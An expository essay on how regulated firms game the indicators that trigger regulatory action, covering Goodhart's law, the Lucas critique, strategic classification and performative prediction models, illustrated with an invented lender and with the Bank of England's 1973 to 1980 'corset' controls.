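# Gaming of indicators that trigger regulatory action

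## What it means to game an indicator that triggers regulation

Many regulations change a firm's obligations when a number it reports, called the trigger indicator, reaches a set value, called the threshold. Banks above a certain size must hold extra capital, and in some countries employers take on further duties once their headcount passes a fixed figure. Regulators use these indicators because what they care about, such as the damage a bank's failure would do, is hard to observe, while banks report their balance sheet totals every quarter. Firms know the threshold and produce the number themselves. Gaming means changing the reported number without a matching change in what it is meant to measure.

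### From activity to cost

Marlow Credit, an invented lender, carries out the activity of making loans to households and small businesses. Accounting rules govern the measurement by determining which contracts count as loans, which companies count as part of Marlow, and on which day the loans are added up. Marlow files its total for 31 December, £10.2 billion, and the regulator publishes it. Because the total is above the £10 billion threshold, the regulator acts, requiring Marlow to fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, which costs the firm £15 million a year.

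The regulator wants to limit the harm to borrowers and other lenders if Marlow collapses, but that harm is not part of this chain. It uses total loans as the indicator because big lenders usually do more damage when they fail. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this kind of assumption synecdoche, or taking a part to stand for the whole.

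To escape the requirement, Marlow must cut its total by a little over £200 million, about 2 per cent, and the total only has to be lower on the reporting date. This saves £15 million a year, or roughly 7.5 pence for every pound cut. A lender with £6 billion of loans has no such incentive, and one with £40 billion would have to shed three quarters of its business. The incentive is strongest near the threshold and near the reporting date, so researchers often look for gaming there.

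### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed "Goodhart's law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management. The paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), drew on problems with a policy that the British authorities had adopted in 1971.

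In his later account, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart explains that central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and that each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might have explained some of the damage, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart recalled the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It therefore describes a tendency and does not predict how fast or how badly a given indicator will fail.

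Marlow's case illustrates the law. Before the rule, a lender with £9.9 billion of loans was probably a little less dangerous than one with £10.2 billion. After the rule, some of the lenders that report £9.9 billion are ones that would have reported £10.2 billion if they hadn't rearranged their year-end figures, so the reported total no longer separates the two groups.

Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and broader. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which reliance on a metric can fail, and notes how widely later writers have interpreted Goodhart's original sentence.

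Davies points out in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart was talking about a statistical relationship between a proxy and the thing policymakers cared about, and did not object to targets as such. The paraphrase of Goodhart's law leaves this out. A thermostat targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. Anyone who wants to eradicate smallpox can likewise safely target the number of infections. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about and not a stand-in for it, though he grants that this does not guarantee success. That caveat matters for trigger indicators because the regulated firm usually supplies the figure. Even a count of smallpox cases would become unreliable if the officials who reported it lost money for every case.

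Goodhart's law can also hold when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a country where sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. To reduce births, the government restricts ring sales. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. The correlation was real, but it depended on a custom of buying rings that couples could drop and still have children.

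### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under the policies of the time. People decide what to do partly by what they expect policy to be, so if the policy changes, their decisions change too, and so do the relationships in the model. Economists had been treating the model's parameters, θ, as fixed. Lucas argued that they should write θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force, and try to estimate how θ changes with λ.

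Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product immediately but learn the general level of prices only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for its own goods and produces more. An economist who studies a period of steady policy will find a stable relationship between higher inflation and higher output. But if a government acts on that finding and keeps inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect it and stop mistaking it for demand, and output returns to its trend. Lucas argued that even years of good forecasts from a model are no evidence about what a different policy would do.

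Goodhart's law concerns a measure that loses its meaning, while the Lucas critique concerns a model that loses its validity when policy changes. Marlow's regulator could run into either problem alone. For example, it might design the threshold using last year's returns, which show 14 lenders above £10 billion, and plan for 14 to hold extra capital. If five of them report totals just below the line after the rule takes effect, the forecast of 14 has failed in the way Lucas described. It would have failed even if all five had honestly and permanently shrunk. Goodhart's law concerns the separate question of whether £9.9 billion still indicates a less dangerous lender.

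Goodhart thinks that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is more general, because it also covers the authorities. Officials like to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. Steele finds the law more pessimistic than the critique, because Lucas offered a remedy, which is to build people's likely reactions into the analysis. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) does this with a formal model in which people report a true value plus some manipulation, at a cost.

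Lucas also held that outsiders can hope to forecast responses to a policy only when it consists of rules people know and understand. A published threshold is such a rule, so it makes Marlow's reaction easier to predict than a supervisor's private judgement would, but it also gives Marlow an exact figure to aim at.

### Improvement, useless change and changes in the number alone

Marlow might get below £10 billion by closing its riskiest line of business, £300 million of loans to people who are already behind on other debts. The total falls and so does the harm that Marlow's failure would do. This is an improvement that the regulator wanted. (Staying above the threshold and holding the extra capital would also do.)

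Marlow might instead turn away £300 million of sound borrowers and keep the risky ones. The fall in lending would be real, and an inspector checking the books would confirm every figure. But the change would serve no purpose, because Marlow would be about as dangerous as before and good customers would have gone without credit. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* retells the classic case, a perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon of the 1950s in which a factory with a production target in tons makes one gigantic nail that breaks no rule but that nobody can use.

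Marlow might instead sell £300 million of loans to another lender on 30 December and agree to buy them back on 2 January, which would change only the indicator.

Miller, Milli and Hardt formalize the distinction in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), a paper on people who adapt to the algorithms that judge them. Y is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and Ŷ is the prediction of Y from what the decision-maker can see. A response is improvement if it causes Y to rise, and gaming if it changes Ŷ but leaves Y where it was. By this test, the giant nail and the December sale are both gaming, and so is turning away sound borrowers, even though every figure in that return is true. An independent measurement on another day would expose the December sale but would only confirm the weight of the nail.

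The test depends on what Y would have been if the firm had responded differently, which nobody can observe for a single firm. Firms also mix improvement with gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) covers this mixed case, in which someone's true standing depends on the combination of the two but the decision-maker sees only the reported values. English hospitals in the early 2000s are an example. Governments there backed waiting-time targets with strong incentives, and by 2002 waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. According to *Improving public services*, a London School of Economics account of Gwyn Bevan's research there, work at the health inspectorate also suggested that English hospitals and ambulance services had gamed their ratings. Bevan concluded that strong incentives produce both better reported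 performance and attempts to game. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, which he wrote with Christopher Hood, argues that when reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations lies behind them, only one of which is "all is well".

### Ways of managing a number

Firms have a fairly small set of methods, and Marlow could use any of them.

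- Timing means moving a transaction to the other side of a reporting date. Marlow agrees £300 million of loans in December and pays them out on 2 January. (Window-dressing by banks, which shrink or improve a balance sheet for the reporting date and then reverse the change, belongs here.)
- Reclassification means moving an activity out of the measured category by changing its label or legal form. Marlow rewrites its car loans as leases, which the indicator leaves out.
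- Relocation means moving an activity to an entity, market or country that the indicator does not cover. Marlow books its new loans through a sister company abroad.
- Stopping just short of the threshold means growing up to the line and no further. Marlow closes its doors to new borrowers at £9.95 billion. If many firms do the same, the result is bunching, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of the threshold with a gap on the other side.
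- Building up before the baseline is possible where a rule limits growth from a starting level. Marlow hears that the regulator will cap growth at 5 per cent over the June total, and lends all it can in May.
- False reporting means filing a figure that the firm knows to be wrong. Marlow leaves £300 million of loans off the return.

Research on taxation suggests that people use the easiest methods first. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's newsletter, the NBER Reporter, the economist Joel Slemrod (2002) ranked timing first among responses to tax. After the American tax reform of 1986, rich households reported much higher incomes. By Slemrod's account, most of the increase came from timing and from shifting income out of the corporate tax base into the individual one, and little was new income from, say, extra work. Anyone who treated reported income as a measure of effort would have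 badly overestimated the effect of lower tax rates.

Reclassification is hard to eliminate because someone has to sort cases into categories described in ordinary language. Drawing on official documents, more than 100 interviews and three case studies, Hood and Piotrowska found it in British public spending. Departments had reason to classify as much spending as they could as "protected" and as little as they could as administration costs. New categories meant to limit the gaming created new boundaries for departments to exploit.

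Hood and Piotrowska distinguish gaming from outright fabrication, much as lawyers distinguish tax avoidance from tax evasion. The list above includes false reporting because it also changes only the number. The two still differ greatly in law and in the evidence they leave. Anyone can read lease contracts signed in December, while a missing £300 million may be discovered only when an inspector opens the files.

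A suspicious change in an indicator does not prove gaming. Several economists have looked for creative accounting by European governments by comparing the yearly change in a country's debt with its yearly deficit, on the theory that a large and lasting gap indicates hidden spending. The gap jumped around the 2008 financial crisis. Hood and Piotrowska explain that governments were openly buying shares in collapsing banks, which added to debt but not to the deficit, and that the British gap rose more than most because Britain had more banking to rescue.

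### Human oversight as an indicator

The same difficulty could arise with human oversight of automated decisions. An oversight indicator, such as the share of decisions reviewed, measures how far people check or decide what automated systems do. Suppose software decides Marlow's loan applications, and the regulator will suspend the software if people review fewer than one decision in ten. Marlow could hire staff to read the files and overturn bad decisions, or it could pay someone to click "approve" on every tenth case. How would firms manage their oversight indicators if crossing a threshold had consequences?

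No one has studied such a regime directly. Researchers have observed how banks and other firms respond to thresholds on money, size and pollution, and others have recorded how people review automated decisions where no threshold applies, so any conclusion about the two together is an inference. Hood and Piotrowska's reasoning about spending figures suggests that the reported numbers alone would not settle the question even after such rules exist. When incentives are added to a measure already in use, the figures from before and after are likely not comparable, because any change in them mixes new ways of reporting with real changes. An oversight indicator created for a threshold would have incentives attached from the start, so its figures would likely be distorted from the start too.

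## What theory predicts when action follows a published number

A regulator about to introduce a threshold usually has years of returns that firms filed when the figures didn't trigger any action. Lucas's critique implies that the regulator cannot tell from those returns alone what the figures will mean under the new rule. The regulator also needs a function that links people's behaviour to the rule they face. For a simple case of reporting, one can write out that function and put numbers in it.

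### Behaviour as a function of the rule

The forecasting models of the 1970s had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, uₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y describes the economy, u is what the government does (the tax rate it sets, for example), ε is chance, and θ contains the parameters that describe how people respond. Economists estimated θ from past data and compared the results of different values of u. Lucas added an equation for the policy itself, uₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ), in which λ is the rule the government follows and η covers its unpredictable departures from that rule. He also replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), so a change of rule alters both u and how people respond to any given u. Economists had counted only the change in u.

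The second effect can be large. Lucas took the case of an investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its taxes. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms expect any credit to be permanent, although governments often make credits temporary so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Let q be the chance that a credit which is absent this year appears next year, and p the chance that a credit now in force survives into next year. In Lucas's model, the extra equipment that firms want when the credit comes in is proportional to

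1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the yearly rate of depreciation. He set r at 14 per cent and δ at 15 per cent. For a credit that almost never comes but then stays for good (q = 0, p = 1), the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts a single year (q = 0.2, p = 0), it equals 1.31, about four and a half times as much. Lucas conceded that a more realistic treatment of delays would probably shrink the ratio. Still, the firms and the credit are the same in both cases, and only the rule behind the credit differs.

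A government also cannot count on the old relationship to last for the first few quarters. Lucas pointed out that some policy changes make θ jump at once. For instance, when people know that an income tax surcharge is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

### A charge on every reported point

Suppose a firm's true state is x points, where more points mean more danger. The regulator sees only the firm's report, and regulation costs the firm b for every point it reports. The firm can lower its report by m points at a cost of m²/(2k). The first few points cost little, since moving one transaction past the reporting date is easy, and each further point costs more. The number k is the firm's ability to game, which includes anything that makes gaming easier, such as a flexible balance sheet, good lawyers or a lack of scruples.

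A firm that under-reports by m gains bm − m²/(2k). Its gain is largest when the last point of under-reporting costs as much as it saves, which happens when m/k = b. The firm therefore chooses m = bk and reports x − bk. This simplifies a model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), with the sign reversed because these firms want a low number, while the agents in that model want a high one.

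Gaming harms the regulator only if firms differ in k, that is, in how well they game the indicator. Suppose b is 2 and k is 10 for every firm. Every report is then 20 points too low, and the regulator adds 20 back. But if k is 5 for half of the firms and 15 for the others, a report of 80 might come from a firm whose true state is 90 or from one whose true state is 110, and no single correction is right for both.

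The size of the damage follows from the variances. If x and k are independent, the squared correlation between report and truth is

Var(x) / (Var(x) + b² Var(k))

A value of 1 means that the report determines the true value exactly, and 0 means that a linear prediction of the true value gains nothing from the report. The table uses standard deviations of 10 for x and 5 for k.

| Cost per reported point (b) | Squared correlation, x and k independent | Squared correlation, more dangerous firms better at gaming | Variance of reports across firms (x and k independent) |
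|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 500 |

The fraction in the formula is also the coefficient from regressing the true value on the reported one, so it is θ(λ) for this model, with b in place of λ. Before the rule, a firm that reports 10 points more than average is 10 points more dangerous than average. At b = 2 it is only 5 points more dangerous on average, and at b = 4 only 2. In this model, one expression gives both the falling correlation of Goodhart's law and the changing coefficient of the Lucas critique. The model also gives a rate of decay, which Goodhart's law does not, because the noise grows with the square of b. To calculate that rate, a regulator would need to know how much k varies among firms, and firms have no reason to reveal this.

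As b rises, reports increasingly reflect firms' gaming ability. At b = 4, differences in that ability account for four fifths of the variation in reports, so the regulator mostly learns which firms are good at gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) contains the general result that, as stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would have acted otherwise. The paper also explains that showing the same actions to more observers can leave the original observers less well informed. If investors start to judge banks by a score that a supervisor publishes, each point matters more to a bank than the supervisor intended, and by this reasoning the supervisor's own information may get worse.

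The third column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between x and k instead of independence. Frankel and Kartik think a similar link is plausible among online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. It might hold for banks too, if the largest and most complicated ones have the most ways to rearrange their books. In this column, the correlation between report and truth reaches zero at b = 4 and is negative at higher values of b, where the firms with the lowest reports are on average the most dangerous.

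### A fixed penalty at a threshold

Most trigger indicators impose a fixed burden at a line and nothing below it. Call the burden F. A firm whose true state is a distance d above the line can avoid F by lowering its report by d, at a cost of d²/(2k). It does so if that cost is less than F, which means if

d < √(2kF)

Marlow Credit, the invented lender with £10.2 billion of loans, faces a burden of £15 million a year if it reports more than £10 billion. If hiding £200 million over the year-end would cost it £2 million, then k is 10,000 and √(2kF) is about 548, with all amounts in millions of pounds. Marlow therefore reports a total below the threshold, as does every lender that can hide loans at the same cost and has a true total of up to roughly £10.55 billion. A lender with £10.6 billion would have to spend £18 million to save £15 million, so it reports its true total and bears the burden.

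The returns then show bunching just under £10 billion and a gap from there to £10.55 billion. If lenders differ in their ability to game the figure, the upper edge of the gap is blurred, because the least able stop gaming at smaller distances from the threshold. The gap widens with the square root of the penalty, so quadrupling the penalty to £60 million doubles the gap to about £1.1 billion.

A threshold damages information differently from a charge per point. Reports well above the threshold remain as informative as before, but those just below it are useless, even when every lender has the same ability. Lenders with true totals of £10.05 billion and £10.5 billion now file the same figure, and no correction can separate them. Frankel and Kartik mention a similar loss when a scale has a maximum, such as the top mark on a test, and people of different quality all reach it.

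Computer scientists study the threshold problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so Contestant changes features only if this secures acceptance at a cost below 2, and then chooses the lowest-cost change that does so. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts selecting pupils by the number of books at home. Parents respond by filling their attics with books that nobody reads.

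Jury's remedy is to anticipate gaming when setting the line. If every lender has Marlow's ability, a regulator that wants to catch all lenders above £10 billion can publish a line at £9.452 billion. Lenders with true totals between £9.452 billion and £10 billion will pay to get under it, and lenders above £10 billion will find that too expensive. The classification is then correct, but it makes a group of harmless lenders spend money on gaming. The remedy fails when lenders' abilities differ. A lender with a quarter of Marlow's k and a true total of £9.8 billion can't get under the new line, so it bears a burden meant for others. A lender with four times Marlow's k can avoid that burden even with a true total of £10.4 billion.

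Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a move is the price of the destination minus the price of the starting point, as it is with books. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that locally optimal rules, those that no small change would improve, are also hard to find. No method finds one in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are equal.

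A regulator with one indicator and one threshold is far from these hard cases, but it does have to guess the costs of gaming. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost for each change a spammer might make. Encouragingly, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

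### Early warnings that look for rising variance

Some methods for predicting sudden change, for example in ecosystems and markets, use growing fluctuations as a warning sign. A system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small shocks, so its swings become larger. A supervisor might watch a reported indicator for the same sign.

The threshold model implies that the sign could vanish when it matters most. Suppose a firm files a report every week and its true state fluctuates from week to week. Below the threshold, it reports the truth. Above the threshold, it reports a figure just under the line if the excess is small enough to hide. The reported series therefore has a ceiling. If the fluctuations are normally distributed and the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the reported series keeps 96 per cent of the true variance. It keeps 75 per cent when the average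 is one standard deviation below the threshold and 34 per cent when the average is at the threshold.

Suppose the true fluctuations grow as the firm nears the line, as a warning method expects. The standard deviation is 4 points when the average is 8 points under the line, 5 when it is 5 points under, and 6 when it reaches the line, so the true variance rises from 16 to 25 to 36. The reported variance rises from about 15 to 19 and then falls to 12, so an analyst would conclude that the firm had become more stable. This result is inferred from the model and assumes that the firm can hide nearly every upward swing. Swings too big to hide would appear in full, as isolated spikes above an otherwise flat top.

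A charge per point leads to the opposite mistake. Each firm subtracts a constant, bk, from its reports, which leaves the variance of its own series unchanged. But the variance of reports across firms rises from 100 to 500 in the table as b goes from 0 to 4, even though no firm's true state has changed. A supervisor comparing firms might mistake this for growing danger.

### A regulator that keeps re-estimating

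An obvious response is to collect new returns after the rule takes effect, estimate the relationship again and adjust the rule. Frankel and Kartik analyse this procedure in a model where someone makes decisions about people, such as how much to lend them, by putting a weight on a figure that those people can manipulate. Before any manipulation the right weight is 1. In their numerical example, where true quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, a weight of w leads to enough manipulation that the best weight on the new data is 1/(1 + w²). Starting from 1 and repeating the calculation gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes it.

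Frankel and Kartik prove that decisions are more accurate at a weight below this resting point of 0.68. Accuracy peaks at about 0.59. At 0.68 the decision-maker is already making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly wastes almost no information, while the drop in manipulation improves the data straight away. But the decision-maker has to commit to the lower weight. Once people have responded to 0.59, the weight that best fits the new data is 0.74, so a regulator that follows its latest estimates will abandon the better rule. The result covers only rules that respond in proportion to the data. Extending it to thresholds is an inference, though a threshold responds about as abruptly as a rule can.

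The procedure may also never settle. If manipulation in the same example is four times as easy, the best weight on the new data becomes 1/(1 + 16w²), and repeating the calculation from 1 makes the weight alternate endlessly between roughly 0.07 and 0.93. One year the regulator nearly ignores the indicator, so firms stop gaming it. The returns then look trustworthy, so the regulator relies on them heavily the next year and the gaming resumes.

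Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when such loops converge in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary statistics with D(θ), the distribution that results when the decision-maker uses rule θ. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other rule does better when each is judged on the data it brings about. The weight of 0.68 is performatively stable, and 0.59 is performatively optimal.

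Repeated re-estimation converges to a single stable rule if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes, γ measures how sharply errors grow with distance from the best rule, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which the rule should be adjusted. People's reactions must therefore be weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best rule. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee disappears if any one of their conditions fails.

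One of their examples involves a threshold for action. The original is abstract, but a bank can illustrate it. Suppose a published forecast gives the chance, between 0 and 1, that the bank will fail. If the forecast is ½ or more, the authorities intervene and the bank survives. If it is below ½, they stay away and the bank fails. A forecast of 1 is wrong because the bank survives, so the forecaster revises it to 0, which is wrong because the bank fails. No forecast is stable, and the forecaster alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

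As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can come true if the outcome depends on it continuously. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows a forecast of ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its curve runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the square's rising diagonal somewhere. At that point R(ŷ) = ŷ, and the forecast is correct. A threshold for action puts a break in the curve, which may then jump over the diagonal, so that no forecast would be correct.

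The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies such smoothness assumptions as the main difference between performative prediction and models that start from people's aims and costs. How much this difference matters to a regulator probably depends on how many firms it oversees. When a regulator slightly moves a threshold that applies to thousands of varied firms, a few of them change their behaviour and the totals shift smoothly. With a dozen large banks, a change in one bank's behaviour can move the whole distribution.

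A rule can also be stable even when a better one exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data that a stable rule generates never contradict it. They distinguish between achieving low error by learning, which means fitting the data as they are, and by steering, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. If a threshold leads most lenders to report £9.99 billion, next year's reports will be very easy to predict, but that accuracy would not be evidence that the regulator understands the lenders any better.

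### Effort drawn to the measured task

So far firms have chosen only how much to under-report, but they also have much useful work to do that no indicator covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure some of an employee's tasks but not others. In a simple version of their model, the employee's fatigue depends on total effort, t₁ + t₂, and the employer can measure only t₁. If the employer pays a bonus for t₁, the employee can earn more without getting more tired by moving time from the second task to the first, so even a tiny bonus is enough to make them abandon the second task. On a fixed salary the employee has no reason to favour either task, and someone who takes some pride in the job may do both.

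Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when a good measure of part of the work exists. The case for rewarding one task gets weaker the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. They also mention that a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word and its staff reporters a salary. Such facts are consistent with the theory but are only weak tests of it.

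No one in this story reports anything false. A regulated firm could likewise meet its target with accurate figures while neglecting something more important. If Marlow's risk department spends December managing the loan total, it isn't examining borrowers. A threshold on the share of automated decisions that people review would resemble payment by the word, because opened files are easy to count but the thought given to each is hard to measure. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, pressure to raise the count would lead reviewers to spend less time thinking about each file, even in a firm that has no wish to deceive. Their theory concerns employment contracts, so this too is an inference.

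The theory suggests remedies other than a better measure. An employer can put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. It can also forbid the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why organisations rely on restrictions where performance is hard to assess. A regulator could similarly ban sales of loans with an agreement to buy them back within the week.

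### When a rule still improves behaviour

Hardt and colleagues judge Jury's decisions by Contestant's original features, and Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as pure gaming. Both assume that people can't improve in response to a rule. The simulated loan applicants in Perdomo and colleagues' paper can't improve either. They all follow m = bk with the same k, so the simulation also leaves out the differences in ability that cause most of the damage in the reporting model.

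The model can also include real improvement by allowing the firm to lower its true state by a points at a cost of a²/(2h), where h is its ability to improve. By the same reasoning as before, the firm chooses a = bh as well as m = bk. Its report falls by b(h + k), and a share h/(h + k) of that fall is real improvement. If h is 5 for every firm, k averages 10 and b is 2, firms become 10 points safer on average but appear to become 30 points safer.

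The share doesn't depend on b. If the regulator doubles the charge to 4, firms become 20 points safer, but the squared correlation between report and truth drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so the regulator has a much poorer idea of which firms are dangerous. A regulator that wants less risk overall might accept this, while one that needs to know where to send its inspectors probably shouldn't. Frankel and Kartik similarly concede that the case for a gentle rule can reverse if the decision-maker values the behaviour that the rule encourages.

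Making gaming harder has no such drawback in the model. If audits halve every firm's k while b stays at 2, firms still become 10 points safer, the real share of the reported change rises from a third to a half, and the squared correlation goes back up from 0.5 to 0.8. Choosing an indicator that is harder to game has a similar effect. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of people who spread their spending over several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit they use on each card and so raises their credit score, but it doesn't make them any less likely to default. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving more weight to the length of someone's credit history if that is harder to manipulate.

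Heavier enforcement can go too far when firms have legitimate reasons to do things that resemble gaming. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models organisations that train a shared AI system without pooling their data and earn rewards according to a score. The organisations gain from harmful gaming if sanctions are below one level, but sanctions above another level also discourage harmless cooperation among them. Marlow, for example, might sell loans in December because another lender offered a good price, and a rule strict enough to stop every suspicious sale would also stop that one.

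## British bank controls of 1973 to 1980 in the monetary statistics

In September 1971 the British authorities introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It lifted the ceilings on bank lending and ended an agreement by which the large high-street "clearing" banks all paid the same interest on deposits. The authorities meant to control credit mainly through interest rates instead. After the reform, several relationships that economists had measured under the old rules stopped holding. Goodhart opened the paper that contains his law with this reform, and described the attempt to operate it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

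### The money figures after 1971

The Bank of England's economists used equations to predict how much money people and firms would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of September 1974, fitted such equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) had significant errors in only two quarters. Broad money (M3), which adds interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was significant. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1 rose by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent.

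Hacche's explanation was that the clearing banks had begun to bid for wholesale deposits, which are large deposits paying market interest rates. The old equations had no term for interest on deposits, because before 1971 it had made no detectable difference. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the episode, adds that the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates had been constant in the earlier data, so nobody could have estimated its effect. After the reform the gap narrowed and at times turned negative. Companies could then profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another, which inflated both loans and deposits. Over six months of 1973, M3 rose £1,000 million more than forecast, and a Treasury study that Goodhart quotes attributed perhaps a third of the excess to this "merry-go-round".

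Goodhart also recalls the Bank making the kind of inference that Lucas would soon warn against. His earlier research with Andrew Crockett had found that imposing lending ceilings had no significant effect on M3. In a paper written for the Treasury before the reform, the Bank reasoned that removing the ceilings shouldn't have much effect either. But the research used data from years when the clearing banks' agreement was in force, and the reform abolished both the agreement and the ceilings.

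This breakdown involved no gaming. Companies on the merry-go-round wanted the interest margin and did not care about M3. The old relationship depended on banking rules that the authorities had changed, so the case fits Lucas's argument better than an account of evasion. Hacche tried to repair the equation by extending the data to the end of 1972 and adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for large deposits. The new term was significant, but the estimated long-run response of M3 to a 1 per cent rise in income also rose, from about 0.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the missing interest rate could explain only part of the failure.

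### How the corset worked

On 15 November 1973 the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, passed on the Prime Minister's demand for a way to slow monetary growth without raising interest rates. The request reached Goodhart, who compared four methods in a memorandum dated 19 November. He recommended a levy on growth in banks' interest-bearing deposits, and the Bank announced a version of it on 17 December. The scheme he devised illustrates Goodhart's law well, but the law came from the collapse of the money equations. When he stated it in July 1975, the scheme had run only once and had collected trivial penalties.

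He wrote in his memorandum that the main aim was "presentational", to reduce the recorded growth of money, and he called the whole exercise "a cosmetic job". He expected most of the business that banks turned away to go through other channels, with little effect on the real economy. A colleague, Gilbert Wood, named the scheme the "corset" because it was an external constraint that concealed internal flab.

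The controls were officially called the supplementary special deposits scheme. The indicator was each bank's interest-bearing eligible liabilities, which were mainly sterling deposits that paid interest and had an original term of two years or less. Certificates of deposit counted whatever their term. A bank could subtract most of its lending to other banks. Ordinary current accounts did not count because they paid no interest and banks could not readily control the amounts held in them. If the total grew faster than an allowed rate, the bank had to place part of the excess in an interest-free deposit at the Bank of England. The Bank activated the scheme three times, and its March 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, records the terms.

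| Announced | Starting level (average over) | Growth allowed without penalty | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | October to December 1973 | 8% over six months, then 1½% a month | February 1975 |
| November 1976 | August to October 1976 | 3% over six months, then ½% a month | August 1977 |
| June 1978 | November 1977 to April 1978 | 4% up to August–October 1978, then 1% a month | June 1980 |

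From November 1974 a bank had to lodge 5 per cent of any excess up to 3 per cent, 25 per cent of the part between 3 and 5 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything more. Suppose a bank's allowed level is £1,000 million and it reports £1,060 million. It lodges 5 per cent of the first £30 million, 25 per cent of the next £20 million and 50 per cent of the last £10 million, which comes to £1.5 million, £5 million and £5 million, or £11.5 million in all. (This treats the bands as percentages of the allowed level. The original notice, reprinted in the Bank of England's *Credit control*, counts them in points of growth over the starting level, which makes the bands a little narrower and the deposit a little larger.)

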